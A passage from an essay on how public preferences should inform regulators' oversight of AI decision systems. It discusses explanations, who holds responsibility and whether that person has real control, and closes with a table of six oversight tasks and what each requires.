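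People also know better than regulators what they could do with an explanation, and when. Some jurors said that in an emergency an explanation could wait. Regulators have good reason to ask the people who will receive a letter what it should contain, how long it should be and when it should arrive. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute add that some people may prefer to leave the burden of understanding a decision to someone they trust.

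Regulators often don't need to know what the majority wants, because people can decide individually whether to get an explanation. A bank can send reasons to the applicants who ask, and a doctor can offer details that a patient may decline. But sometimes everyone has to share one system. A transplant service can't run an opaque system for the patients who prefer accuracy and a readable one for the rest, because they are all waiting for the same kidneys. Surveys and juries matter most for these shared choices, but an average isn't enough. A regulator should also know how many people strongly object, and whether they are the ones most likely to lose out.

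Public opinion also deserves weight on who has to answer for a decision. In the Danish survey, people cared more about having a physician responsible than about anything else, including an explanation. No test of a system's accuracy could show that they were wrong to want that. Some philosophers argue that people should have a chance to be heard even when it makes no difference to the result, just as a court hears a defendant whose guilt is already clear.

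People can be satisfied with an arrangement that gives the responsible person very little control, as many job seekers were when a human chose only among the applicants the AI had let through. A physician who signs off a hundred AI diagnoses in an hour is formally responsible for them but is mainly there to take the blame. A regulator can use people's preferences to decide who should be responsible, but has to check on site whether that person has the time, information and authority to overrule the system.

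### Six oversight tasks

Overseers need more than explanations, and for some tasks explanations aren't the most important thing. They can also run checks that don't require asking anyone what they prefer. A hospital can test whether its doctors catch the AI's mistakes by slipping known errors into their work and counting how many they notice. The health insurer with automated claims payment regularly checks a share of the claims to make sure the system is still accurate.

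| Task | What it needs | How far preferences inform it |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting a decision | The facts and reasoning the system actually used; someone with the power to change the outcome | A lot: affected people know which reasons they could use, though not whether those reasons are true |
| Catching single errors | An output the user can check faster than she could redo the work; enough time; skill at the task | Very little: people often like explanations that don't help them, so overseers should count the errors caught |
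| Finding bias | Outcomes for each group over many cases; access to sensitive data; a way to trace the cause | Little on how to find it; more on which differences are unfair |
| Approving a system | Trials with the people who will use it; a comparison with the best readable alternative | Partly: people can say which errors are worst and how many are too many, but not how many the system makes |
| Monitoring a system in use | Records; regular checks against real results; someone able to stop it | Very little, except on how much harm should lead to a shutdown |
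| Assigning responsibility | A named person or organisation with the time, information and authority to act | A lot on who should answer; nothing on whether they have real control |
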